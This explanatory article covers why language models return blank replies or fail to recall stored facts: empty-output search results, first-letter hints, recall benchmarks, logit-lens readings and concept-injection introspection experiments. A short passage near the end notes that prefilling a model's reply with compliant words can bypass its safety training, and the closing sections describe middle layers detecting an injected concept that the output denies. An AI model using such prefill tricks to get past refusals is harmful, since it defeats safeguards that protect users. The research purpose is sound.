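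### Why the likeliest complete reply can be blank

Before chat assistants, researchers found that translation models often gave an empty translation a higher probability than any other. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, searched for a model's single most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. Checking every possible output is impossible, but adding a token can only lower a translation's probability, so their program could drop any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one it had found. The empty translation was the most probable output for 51.8 percent of the sentences.

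Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel repeated the search with a Chinese-to-English model in *MAP's not dead yet* and got 57.7 percent. In one example, the blank has a log-probability of −7.91, and the good translation "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." has −9.60. The blank is more than five times as likely, although the model would produce it only about once in 2,700 tries.

A simple case shows how something so rare can come first. Say a blank has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the rest of the probability is divided equally among 20,000 good sentences. Each sentence then has a probability of about 1 in 20,000, half that of the blank. If we search for the single likeliest reply, we get nothing, but if we sample, we get a good sentence 9,999 times out of 10,000. More generally, when N good replies share the probability equally, a blank with probability ε beats each of them if

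ε > (1 − ε)/N, or ε > 1/(N + 1).

Greedy decoding usually avoids the problem because it picks the most likely token at each step instead of comparing whole replies. If the 20,000 sentences begin with 50 different words, those words have an average probability of about 2 percent each, far above the end token's 0.01 percent. Greedy decoding therefore starts with a word, even though the finished sentence may be less likely than an empty reply. It gives an empty reply only if the end token is the most likely first token. In Stahlberg and Byrne's experiment, greedy decoding produced no empty translations, and neither did beam search, which keeps several partial translations at once (ten in this experiment).

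Stahlberg and Byrne attribute the empty translations to a failure of the models, which do not properly capture whether a translation conveys the source. Yoshida and colleagues reply that a perfectly trained model could also produce them. If a tiny fraction of the training examples are blank by mistake, an accurate model will reproduce that fraction. By the formula above, that can be enough to make a blank the most likely single output when there are many good replies.

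Their argument explains why an empty translation ranked first more often for longer Chinese sentences, even though it was less probable for them. As sentences got longer, the number of acceptable translations grew faster than the probability of a blank fell. But the argument can't explain everything. They also tested a model trained to finish short stories, using much cleaner training text, and it still gave blanks a probability of 4 or 5 in 10,000, which they attribute to error in the model.

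In either case, an empty top reply is poor evidence of missing knowledge. The search on LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model without chat training, returned a blank for 70.7 percent of 1,000 prompts, and most of the exceptions were factual questions with a single answer. Open-ended questions have many more good replies, so each gets a smaller share of the probability. The problem is also mostly in the past, since chat services sample their replies or decode greedily instead of searching for the most likely complete reply. If such a service returns a blank for the Boardwalk question, the place to look for the cause is the first token.

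### How likely is an immediate end?

*The Silence of the LLaMbs* claims that chat models almost never give a blank reply because their training data contained none. Its author guarantees this but didn't inspect any training data. The post does report measurements, which we can compare with those of Yoshida and colleagues.

| Model | Prompts | Probability of an immediate end | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
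| LLaMA-7B, no chat training | 1,000 instructions | 0.00011, or 1 in 9,000 | *MAP's not dead yet* |
| Alpaca, LLaMA-7B trained on instructions | The same 1,000 | 0.000018, or 1 in 56,000 | *MAP's not dead yet* |
| Guanaco, LLaMA-7B trained on conversations | The same 1,000 | 0.0000025, or 1 in 400,000 | *MAP's not dead yet* |
| Gemma 2 2B | Typical prompts in a set of 60 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 7 billion | *The Silence of the LLaMbs* |
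| Gemma 3 1B | Typical prompts in a set of 60 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 4 billion | *The Silence of the LLaMbs* |
| Gemma 2 2B | The most effective request for an empty output | 0.033, or 1 in 30 | *The Silence of the LLaMbs* |
| Gemma 3 1B after ten training examples of silence | Requests for silence | 0.997 | *The Silence of the LLaMbs* |

The LLaMA family results fit the claim. Training on complete replies made an immediate end six times less likely in Alpaca and 44 times less likely in Guanaco. Yoshida and colleagues expected such a drop, for the same reason the post gives. The Gemma probabilities are at least 10,000 times lower still, but the comparison is rough because the prompts and models differ.

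The LLaMA numbers are geometric means, which can hide a few prompts that often produce blanks. If 999 prompts had an end probability of 0.00001 and one had 0.5, the geometric mean would still be about 0.00001. The ordinary average, which determines how many blanks users see, would be about 50 times higher. So these figures show that an immediate end is very unlikely on a typical prompt, but not that it almost never happens across all prompts.

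The last row is the best evidence for the post's explanation. After ten examples that paired a request for silence with an empty reply, Gemma 3 1B almost always gave an empty reply when asked for silence, and it still answered all 20 ordinary prompts. Evidently, nothing in the model's design had prevented empty replies. But ten examples might be enough to teach a small model many other unusual habits, so the result doesn't prove that empty replies were absent from the original data. A better test would train two copies of a model on the same conversations, with a few empty replies added for only one copy.

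The post's claim that no amount of prompting can reliably produce behaviour missing from the training data is too strong. Without any training, one request raised the end probability in Gemma 2 from about one in billions to one in 30. Prompting may have a larger effect in larger models, if the blanks in *Cross-Model Semantic Void Convergence Under Embodiment Prompting* really came from the models. The training data may also contain near-blanks. For 46 of the 1,000 prompts, Alpaca's most likely complete reply was "nooutput" in angle brackets, presumably a placeholder learned from its training examples.

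Training can also make a model more likely to end its reply early. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes under-trained models that produce their end token among the first few tokens. To separate blank replies from wrong answers, it reports the share of replies that contain any text and the accuracy among those replies. If 80 percent of replies contain text and 90 percent of those are right, overall accuracy is 72 percent, and the separate figures show that the model's main problem is stopping early.

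Some developers deliberately train models to stay silent. *DiscussLLM* (2025) teaches Llama 3 8B to join group discussions only when it has something to add, and to produce a special "silent" token at all other turns. This is hard to get right. In *When2Speak* (2026), four models with 4 to 70 billion parameters spoke at only 21 to 26 percent of the turns where they should have after similar training. They stayed silent at the rest because they had learned to be reluctant to speak, so their silence doesn't show whether they had an answer.

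For larger models from 2026, the closest measurements are of the most likely first token. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) reports that on school maths problems this token has an average probability of 0.995 in Gemma 4 31B and 0.974 in Qwen3.6-27B. That leaves at most 0.5 and 2.6 percent, respectively, for all other tokens, including the end token. The version of Gemma 4 without chat training spreads its probability much more widely. This suggests that blank replies may also be rare because post-training makes one first token so likely that every alternative becomes unlikely, whether or not the data contained blank replies.

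### What a low probability leaves open

If "Oasis" has a probability of one in 100,000 at the start of the reply, the cause could be a knowledge gap, a recall failure or suppression.

The ratio between the probabilities of "Oasis" and "Blur" can help because raising the end token's logit doesn't change it. If Oasis is 50 times as likely as Blur, and the gap disappears for clubs where neither band started, the model has probably connected Oasis with the Boardwalk. If the ratio is close to one, we learn much less, because a missing fact, a recall failure, or training that had lowered the score of the name itself would each produce that result.

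An unlikely opening can also lead to a correct answer. Kim and No forced Qwen2.5-7B to start its maths solutions with its twentieth most likely first token, which was about 50,000 times less likely than its top choice. Accuracy fell only from 87.7 to 85.4 percent, and in Gemma 4 31B it hardly changed. Solving a maths problem is different from recalling a band, but the result suggests that the probability of the first token may not be a good measure of what the model could go on to say.

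Raising the temperature is an inefficient way to reach such openings. Even at temperature 2, Qwen's twentieth-ranked first token had a probability of only 0.18 percent, so it would appear at least once in eight attempts about 1.4 percent of the time. The higher temperature also makes mistakes more likely in the rest of the reply. Forcing the first token and decoding the rest as usual avoids both problems.

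Models that reason before they reply have no single first-position probability, because the visible reply depends on the reasoning before it. The overall chance of a blank is an average over every possible line of reasoning r:

p(blank | x) = Σ p(r | x) × p(end | x, r).

Kainan and Zychlinski get around this in two open reasoning models by inserting an empty reasoning section and reading the next-token probabilities. This gives a clear number, but it measures the model without reasoning, when it may recall less or decline more often than it does in normal use.

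Some services that host models return no next-token probabilities. When Kainan and Zychlinski tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the services returned only the 20 most likely tokens. That was enough to recognise refusals with high accuracy, but it is less useful for studying an unlikely answer, because a name missing from the list could rank 21st or 50,000th. Researchers can count replies instead, but this is slow. If a model returns a blank once in 10,000 replies on average, a researcher would need to send about 30,000 requests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one.

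## Can repeated attempts and hints bring the answer out?

The arithmetic for a rare blank also applies to an answer that never appears. Suppose a model has a probability p of naming Oasis each time someone asks the Boardwalk question. It will miss on all of n independent attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper bound, the highest success rate that n failures leave plausible:

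p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The bound is 31 percent after 8 failures, 14 percent after 20 and 0.3 percent after 1,000. An answer that comes out one time in ten would fail to appear in 20 attempts about 12 percent of the time. Even 1,000 failures don't show that the weights lack the fact, since a trained probe can give the top rank to an answer that the model never gave in 1,000 samples.

A success can be just as hard to interpret, because the model may have guessed. If a model has learned only that the band came from Manchester and picks evenly among 20 Manchester bands, it has about a 64 percent chance of naming Oasis at least once in 20 attempts. So it helps to change the question, such as by adding a hint, and see whether the success rate rises by more than guessing can explain.

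### Words that models recognise but don't produce

Xia and colleagues did this with words instead of facts, giving six open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families 2,406 dictionary definitions (1,503 English and 903 Chinese) and asking for the word. They removed proper nouns, accepted synonyms, and had a model reword the definitions so that the prompts would not match dictionary entries. Each model had 21 attempts at each word, one with greedy decoding and 20 sampled at temperature 1. A word counted as a failure only if none of the 21 attempts produced an acceptable answer.

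The models failed on 15 to 29 percent of the English words and 57 to 72 percent of the Chinese ones, which were harder by design. They then took a recognition test on the same definitions, choosing each word from four options shown in four different orders. A word counted as recognised if the model chose it at least three times out of four, and as unrecognised if it did so at most once. Recognised failures outnumbered unrecognised ones by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese.

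Blind guessing can't explain this, but a model can also pass a multiple-choice test by working out which option best fits the definition. To test how much this strategy could explain, Xia and colleagues replaced the correct word with a decoy, a real word that nearly fit. The models consistently chose the decoy in 28 to 41 percent of cases. When the correct word was present, they chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than that, but its better fit could account for some of the difference.

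The ratios also depend heavily on how hard the test is. They fell to 5.7 to 1 and 3.2 to 1 when the wrong options were chosen to resemble the definition. Four of the models also had to define the word when shown it, and counting a word as recognised only if the model passed both tests lowered the ratios to 3.9 to 1 in English and 1.7 to 1 in Chinese. The strictest count treats a word as unrecognised if the model failed either test or the result was ambiguous. This lowered the Chinese ratio to 0.65 to 1, meaning that most of the words the models failed to produce counted as unrecognised. It is fairly safe to conclude that models recognise many English words they fail to produce, but not that they do so eleven times out of twelve.

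### What a first letter adds

A hint tests whether a model can produce a word without seeing it among options. Asked for the word for the belief that a country should run its foreign relations without consulting others, Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts, though it picked "unilateralism" from four options regardless of their order. When told that the word begins with "u", it produced "unilateralism" in all 20 samples. It never did so in 20 samples without the letter or in 20 with a wrong letter.

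Few cases were this clear. The table gives the share of failed words that the model produced at least once, pooled over the six models. For Chinese, the hint was the first character instead of the first letter.

| What the model received | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompt again, 20 samples | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| The correct first letter or character, 20 samples | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| A wrong one, 20 samples and a greedy attempt | 4.8% | 1.3% |

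The first row is a matched retry, which repeats the original prompt with new random draws, because a set of words selected for 21 failures will include some that were merely unlucky. The correct hint raised the recovery rate above the retry's by 50.3 percentage points in English and 29.8 in Chinese. The retry also shows that the zero-success bound is cautious. If every failed English word had the same chance of appearing, a recovery rate of 11.2 percent in 20 samples would mean about 0.6 percent per sample, far below the 14 percent that the bound allows.

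The wrong hint rules out the possibility that any hint would help, for example by steering the model away from the wrong answer it usually gives. But a model that follows the wrong hint can't give the correct word, so this condition isn't a neutral baseline. That is why the model produced the correct word less often with the wrong hint than on the retry, and why comparing the correct hint with the wrong one would exaggerate the correct hint's benefit.

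Several words may fit a definition, so the letter may help only by identifying the one the researchers want. Three annotators checked the failed English words and confirmed that 330 of 640 were each the only good answer to their definition. On those words, the hint added 50.5 points, almost the same as before.

The hint also worked on many words that the models had failed to recognise. In English it brought out 49 percent of these, compared with 63 percent of the recognised ones. So failing a multiple-choice test is not good evidence that a model lacks a word.

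### Retrieval or constrained search?

The letter could have worked in two ways. The model may already have linked the definition to "unilateralism", and the letter helped it retrieve the word. Or the model may have searched the words stored in its weights for one that begins with "u" and fits the definition. The weights contain "unilateralism" in both cases, but in the second, the model may not have linked the word to the definition until it did the search.

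Xia and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with two controls. The first used pseudowords, invented words with definitions of their own. When given a pseudoword's first letter or character, the models produced the pseudoword in none of 1,600 English cases and one of 1,596 Chinese cases. This rules out the possibility that the models simply assemble plausible strings of letters, but they could still be searching for an answer. The prompt asks for a real word, and a search among real words would never find an invented one.

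The second control gave the first letter of a decoy, a real word that was not the answer. The models produced the English decoys 14 to 21 percent of the time. For the same definitions, they produced the correct word 53 to 73 percent of the time when given its first letter. Some of the gap came from more generous scoring of the correct words. With equal scoring, the correct word came out 2.0 to 2.9 times as often as the decoy in English and 1.6 to 2.0 times in Chinese. The hint therefore doesn't bring out every real word equally well. But the decoys generally fitted their definitions less well, so a search would also favour the correct word.

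The best comparison uses only decoys and correct words that fit about equally well. In English, the correct word came out 62 percent of the time and the decoy 33 percent, which is hard to explain by search alone. But this result is based on only 44 definitions, and the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 8 to 48 points. In Chinese, the two rates were almost equal, at 32 and 31 percent. The English difference could also reflect how common the words are, or how often they appear near the words in the definition. To settle this, researchers would need to find the correct word in the model's activations before giving the hint.

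### Hints on factual questions

The first-letter hint did almost nothing when Xia and colleagues tried it on 300 facts covering world capitals, chemical elements and two-digit multiplications. Among the failures that models recognised, the correct hint brought out the answer in 2.0 percent of cases and a wrong hint in 1.3 percent. This result may have little bearing on questions like the Boardwalk one. Four models of very different sizes each failed on 96 to 101 of the 300 items, and 90 of the items were multiplications. If the multiplications account for most of the failures, the models mainly had trouble with answers they would have to calculate.

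Hints often worked in a larger experiment on facts. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested 16 open models on three sets of English quiz questions. They started the reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. This hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, while a random first token lowered accuracy. These figures exclude one-token answers, for which the hint would be the whole answer. "Oasis" might well be a single token, so a first letter would be a fairer hint for the Boardwalk question.

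The hint worked best when the correct token was already likely. It fixed about two-thirds of the errors where that token had ranked second to fifth, but also nearly a third of those where it had ranked below the top thousand. This is more evidence that a low first-token probability doesn't mean the fact is missing.

A first token can still give the answer away. Sok and colleagues point out that anyone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris. To control for this, they pair questions that have the same type of answer, such as a place, and try each question with its own answer's first token and with its partner's. They match the pairs so that the model initially assigns the two tokens about the same probability. For the Olympics question, the tokens might be "P" for Paris and "L" for London.

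Both starts changed the model's answer on most questions, at similar rates, so a change of answer after a hint shows only that the model was unsure. But the four models tested continued the correct start more confidently in 60 to 67 percent of cases, where chance would give 50, so on average they did more than pick any place that begins with the right letter. This is weak evidence for a single question, since the models continued the wrong start more confidently in a third of cases or more. Matching by type also leaves other clues, such as the date 1900, which might favour Paris even in a model that had never stored the fact.

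### Asking the model what kind of failure it is

A model's own report would be a much simpler way to tell a recall failure from missing knowledge, if it were reliable. Xia and colleagues let their models answer "TOT" (tip of the tongue) for a word they know but can't retrieve, or "DK" for one they don't know. If these reports were accurate, models that fail to recall a word should answer "TOT" more often when they later recognise it than when they don't.

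When the researchers asked straight after rejecting a model's wrong answer, the odds of a "TOT" (tip-of-the-tongue) report were 1.06 times as high for recognised failures as for unrecognised ones. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.75 to 1.50, so there was no clear link, though a modest one in either direction is possible.

How often a model reported "TOT" depended heavily on the model and on when it was asked. Across 14 models, each asked about the same 1,503 English definitions in a new conversation, the number of reports ranged from 4 for Gemma 3 27B to 1,468 for Mistral 7B. Llama 3.1 70B reported "TOT" only 10 times in that setting, but chose it for 78 percent of its recognised failures when asked just after a rejected answer.

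The timing matters partly because a model in a new conversation may answer about a different word. Given one definition, a model correctly produced "adventure", but when asked separately for the first letter it gave "E", apparently for "escapade". Rejecting the wrong answer first makes it clearer which word the question is about.

The variety among a model's 20 sampled answers predicted failure much better than the model's own confidence ratings. Models were asked beforehand to rate from 0 to 100 how confident they were of recognising the word, and these ratings were no better than chance at predicting whether they would produce it. When one failed word and one successful word were picked at random, the failed word had the more varied answers 73 to 81 percent of the time. But variety did not reliably show which of the failed words a model would recognise.

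### Facts that are stored but not recalled

The hint experiments mostly use open models that are small by current standards. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models, including larger commercial ones, on WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions on each.

Two of the questions test whether a fact is encoded. In one, the model completes a passage cut off just before the answer. The other adds a direct question to the same passage. The model answers without reasoning first, and the fact counts as encoded if the model passes either question. It passes a question if more than half of its gradable replies are correct.

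A fact counts as known only if the model passes all four questions that come without the passage, two in the original direction and two reversed. The other four questions are multiple-choice versions.

The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but could not recall 25 to 33 percent without reasoning (the paper's results section gives 26 to 34 percent). In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that were encoded but not directly known. Even with reasoning, the strongest models could not recall about 11 or 12 percent of all facts.

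Much of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact needs one success to count as encoded and four to count as known. As an extreme case, suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of passing any question, independently of the others. Then 99 percent of facts would count as encoded (1 − 0.1²) but only 66 percent as known (0.9⁴), even though both kinds of question are equally difficult.

GPT-5's results show this effect. Of the facts it encoded, it recalled 83 percent in the original direction and 74 percent in reverse, but only about 65 percent in both. Many of its "unrecalled" facts are therefore ones it can state when asked the other way round. A user who asks the harder question still gets a recall failure, but the figures don't show that frontier models are unable to bring out a quarter to a third of what they store.

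The failures follow a pattern that differences in difficulty alone would not predict so well. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 percent of facts from popular Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent from rarely visited ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6 percent of those from popular pages and 63.3 percent of those from rarely visited ones, a gap of about 21 points. In the Gemma 3 family, going from 1 to 27 billion parameters cut the share of facts that were neither encoded nor known from 85 to 23 percent, while recall failures made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

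Reversed questions were harder for almost every model when it had to produce the answer. In multiple choice, they were no harder than the direct questions, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that models store the link in both directions but can't always recall it in reverse. The decoy results are a reason for some caution, because a model can often choose a correct option by elimination. If only one of four bands came from Manchester, a model could pick Oasis without having linked it to the Boardwalk in either direction.

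### Could the passage give the answer away?

The encoding test supplies about a hundred words of context, and a capable model might infer the missing name from them. If so, the test would count some facts as stored when they are not, and the model's failures to recall them would be due to missing knowledge.

To guard against this, Calderon and colleagues turned reasoning off during the encoding test and told the model that built the benchmark to reject guessable blanks, such as the country after "Airlink is based in Johannesburg". But the same instructions give "tennis player" as an acceptable blank at the end of a sentence about Liam Broady, a "British professional". A model that had never read about Broady could guess that some of the time. Other blanks are much harder to guess, such as the name of the bassist Bobby Paterson in a passage about the Scottish band Love and Money.

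We can calculate how often the models would have to guess correctly for guessing to explain the results. GPT-5 failed to encode about 4.7 percent of facts, and another 33.7 percent were encoded but not directly known. If none of that second group were stored, GPT-5 would lack 38.4 percent of the facts and would have correctly inferred 88 percent of those (33.7 of 38.4) from the passage. For Gemini 3 Pro, the same calculation gives 93 percent.

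This seems implausibly high for blanks chosen to be hard to guess. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, got only 14 percent of the facts right from the same passages, including any it had stored, so the passages don't just state the answer. A larger model would infer more, but we can't tell from this comparison how much more. But at a guessing rate of 50 percent, GPT-5 would lack only about 9 percent of the facts, and most of the facts it failed to recall would still be stored.

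Researchers could measure the guessing rate directly, instead of assuming it, by testing the model on facts known to be absent from its training data, such as later events. They would write passages about these facts in the same style and count how often the model completes them correctly.

The effect of reasoning is weaker evidence that the facts were stored. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the encoded facts that models didn't directly know, but at most 20 percent of those they hadn't encoded. Calderon and colleagues see this as a sign that reasoning helps models recall what they have stored. The result fits that explanation, but facts that are easy to infer from a passage may also be easier to infer by reasoning.

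### Why reasoning helps with simple facts

A question like the Boardwalk one has no steps to work through, so it isn't obvious why reasoning should help. Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to reason were right at least once in eight attempts more often, and were also right more consistently. The gain in consistency counts against the explanation that reasoning only makes the answers more varied, so that a correct guess turns up more often. In three of the Gemma 3 models, which were only prompted to think step by step, consistency fell, so their extra successes may well be extra guesses.

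Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the cause by switching reasoning on and off in the same models. They sampled up to 100 answers to each of 2,000 short factual questions, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Reasoning raised the share of questions that a model answered correctly at least once, nearly doubling it in some cases, and the advantage often grew with the number of samples.

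Part of the benefit of reasoning came from the extra computation alone. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6 percent without reasoning to 26.2 percent on one question set, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on the other. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length of the filler mattered, not just the switch to reasoning mode. On the first set, the benefit increased with the amount of filler up to about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

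The content of the reasoning also helped. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash named Jitari Malla. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then turned reasoning off and gave the model the facts from that reasoning, except the one that stated the answer. It again answered correctly. When they replaced the facts with filler of similar length, it named the seventh king. For the Boardwalk question, recalling the club's other early gigs might help in the same way as listing the kings.

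These recalled facts can also be wrong and lead the model to a wrong answer. On the first question set, the final answer was right 41.4 percent of the time when every checked fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 26.4 percent when at least one was false. Harder questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but attempts with false facts were still right less often than other attempts at the same question. A wrong answer after reasoning therefore doesn't prove that the model lacked the fact it was asked for.

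Reasoning can help a model recall an answer, so during a settings check it is better to raise the token limit than to turn reasoning down.

### Designing the test for a blank reply

A comparison is fair only if each condition gets the same number of attempts. In the word experiment, the English failure rate was 35.1 percent when a greedy attempt was followed by one sample, but 22.3 percent when it was followed by 20. Xia and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked for step-by-step thinking, with five samples per word. Comparing this with a 20-sample retry would have understated the prompt's benefit, so they cut the retry to five samples too. Thinking step by step then added 31.1 points in English and 5.8 in Chinese.

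Decoding settings need to vary too, because an answer missing at one temperature can appear at another. In this study, changing them made little difference. When the researchers reran the two smallest models at temperature 0.7, and again with the least likely tokens removed, the English failure rate rose by 3 to 4 points. At least 98 percent of the original failures remained failures, and the effect of the hint barely changed. At a temperature of 0.1, the failure rate would probably have risen further.

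In the Boardwalk question, a model could guess "Oasis" from the hint "O" without having stored where the band first played, because few famous Manchester bands begin with that letter. A question about a club that doesn't exist can serve as a control, since the model can't have stored the answer.

| Test, with 20 attempts each | If the model stored the Boardwalk fact | If it only knows that Oasis came from Manchester |
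|---|---|---|
| The same question again | "Oasis" about as often as before | "Oasis" about as often as before |
| The question with the letter "O" | "Oasis" more often | "Oasis" more often |
| The question with the letter "B" | "Oasis" rarely, perhaps "Blur" | "Oasis" rarely, perhaps "Blur" |
| An invented Manchester club, with the letter "O" | "Oasis" less often than for the Boardwalk | "Oasis" about as often as for the Boardwalk |

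Only the last test separates the two cases. Its result could be misleading if the model declines because it doesn't recognise the other club, so it makes sense to repeat the test with a real but obscure one. The size of the difference also matters. Twenty successes for the Boardwalk and none for the other club would be convincing, but 12 against 8 could easily be chance.

The wrong letter is also useful when the original reply was blank or evasive. If the model returned nothing without a hint but answers "Blur" when given "B", then any hint is enough to make it attempt an answer. Twenty earlier blanks are then no evidence about what it can recall, because it never tried a name in any of them. The zero-success bound still applies to those blanks, but it limits how often the model will say "Oasis", not how often it would be right if it did answer.

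A correct hint can also get past a learned refusal. Sok and colleagues note that starting a model's reply with a few compliant words can be enough to bypass its safety training. If "O" brings out "Oasis", and the invented club shows that the letter alone was not enough to produce the answer, the fact was probably in the weights. But as with rewording, the reply doesn't show whether the hint prompted recall or got past a refusal.

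## What do the middle layers show when the output denies something?

The tests so far use only a model's output. Anyone who has the weights can also examine the intermediate layers. Suppose a 64-layer model leaves the Boardwalk question blank, but its activations at layer 50 already favour "Oasis". The model has then partly computed an answer, and a researcher can investigate how the last 14 layers changed it.

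### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

A layer doesn't replace the activations it receives but adds an update to them. If h(k) stands for the activations after layer k, and F(k+1) for the next layer's update, then

h(k+1) = h(k) + F(k+1).

After the last layer, L, the model rescales the activations to a standard size, a step called normalisation. It then multiplies them by its output matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. In terms of a middle layer k, the logits are

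logits = W · Norm(h(k) + F(k+1) + … + F(L)).

The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, drops all the later updates:

lens(k) = W · Norm(h(k)).

Softmax then gives probabilities as usual. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the derivation, which shows that a reading is the output the model would give if every layer after k added nothing.

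But the later layers always add something, and training fitted the output matrix to activations that include their updates, so readings from early layers are often poor. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that very common tokens dominate the early readings, and that deeper layers replace them with rarer tokens that suit the context. In two older models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, Belrose and colleagues found that the top token in more than half the layers was often the last input token.

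Readings from later layers can also be inaccurate. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the lens's average token probabilities differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, which means the lens typically gave the tokens that the model favoured probabilities 16 to 32 times lower than the model did. By the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia models differed by only 0.0068 bits, even though one model was about 75 times the size of the other.

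The result also depends on which output matrix is used. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) takes activations after the words "The keys to the cabinet" from an early stage in the training of Pythia-1B. Reading them through the output matrix from that stage gives "is" a higher score than "are", but reading them through the matrix from the end of training gives "are" the higher score.

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues corrects for some of this. For each layer, they train a matrix A and a constant b that convert the activations into the form the output matrix expects:

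tuned lens(k) = W · Norm(A · h(k) + b).

Training the tuned lens adjusts A and b until its readings match the model's final output as closely as possible on ordinary text. This makes the readings much less biased and better at predicting the output, especially in early layers. But a researcher studying a blank reply wants to find where the middle layers disagree with the output, and the training reduces that disagreement. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used the plain lens in *Do Llamas Work in English?* because the trained correction would "optimize away" the signal they were looking for. How much of the signal it removes probably depends on how closely the prompt resembles the training text, so both lenses are worth trying.

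Neither lens can show that information is absent. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may rely on information that never appears as a top token. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) explains mathematically that if the output matrix hardly responds to some direction in the activations, information stored along that direction can be fully present and still barely affect the token probabilities. The plain lens uses the same matrix, so it has the same limitation. The model may therefore have stored the fact even if "Oasis" never shows up at any layer.

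### Planting something to detect

With a question like the Boardwalk one, nobody knows what the middle layers should contain. In concept-injection experiments, researchers avoid this problem by adding a direction they chose to the activations, which is called steering, and then asking the model about it.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced the method in 2025 and reported that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the added concept about 20 percent of the time. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues adapted it to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model whose layers they could read.

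The researchers first made a direction for each of nine concepts, such as cats, death and programming, by comparing the model's activations on prompts like "Please talk about cats" and "Please talk about anything". They then gave the model a conversation that began with a fixed message and reply. While the model processed this first exchange, they added one concept's direction to layers 21 to 42 of 64.

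A language model stores some of its intermediate results for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The researchers removed the direction before the next message, so only these stored results still carried the concept. In that message, the researchers asked, "Do you detect an injected thought in your previous message?" They started the model's reply with "The answer is" and measured the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

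The conversation text was the same with and without the added concept, and the model generated nothing while the direction was active. It therefore couldn't infer the answer from the wording or from its own odd replies, so any difference had to come from the stored results.

### "Yes" at layer 60, "no" in the reply

At the output, the probability of "yes" rose only from 0.2 percent without a concept to 0.3 percent with one. Someone reading sampled replies would have concluded that the model detected nothing.

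By contrast, when a concept had been added, the logit lens showed the probability of "yes" starting to rise around layer 48, well after the last layer the researchers had altered. It approached 100 percent around layers 58 to 62, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. The researchers combined several forms of the word, including capitalised versions and the Chinese 是, in case one form was more probable in the middle layers and another in the output.

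The difference between the two conditions is more trustworthy than the height of that peak. Belrose and colleagues found that the form of the activations often changes abruptly at the final layer, so the lens may be inaccurate at the layers just before it. This could inflate the reading for "yes" at layer 60, but it should do so whether or not the researchers had added a concept. The gap between the two conditions was largest at those layers, which is good evidence that the activations there carried information about the injection.

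Some of that information reached the output when the prompt changed. The researchers added a document explaining how a model could access its earlier activations, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" then rose to 39.9 percent with a concept but only 0.8 percent without one. Filler text of the same length had little effect with this wording of the question.

But the content of the document can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers asked more vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", Latin dummy text worked best. It gave an accuracy of 84 percent, averaged over trials with and without a concept, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Falsely telling the model that they had retrained its weights worked about as well as describing the method correctly. One poetic text made the model answer "yes" 47 percent of the time with no concept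 present, and adding a concept lowered that rate.

Two larger models gave mixed results. The table shows the same averaged accuracy for the question about injected thoughts.

| Model | Without a document | With the explanatory document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |

In the Llama model, the document made "yes" the answer to almost everything, with 97 percent false positives. It helped in Qwen2.5-72B, but so did every other document. The signal fell in the last layers of all three models, so this late fall has been more consistent across models than the effect of the explanation.

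### Is the "yes" about the injection?

Adding a direction to a model's activations might simply make it more likely to say "yes". Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found this effect in Llama 3.1 8B in *Detecting the Disturbance*. In one setting, the model appeared to detect injections with 97 percent accuracy. But the injection raised the logit of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. A middle-layer "yes" in that model would therefore be very weak evidence of detection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) describes the same problem and notes that it may not arise in larger models.

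Yet the same small model could identify which of ten sentences the researchers had altered, with up to 88 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent by chance. A general push towards "yes" can't explain that result. The model did carry information about the change, and the yes-or-no question was a bad way to measure it.

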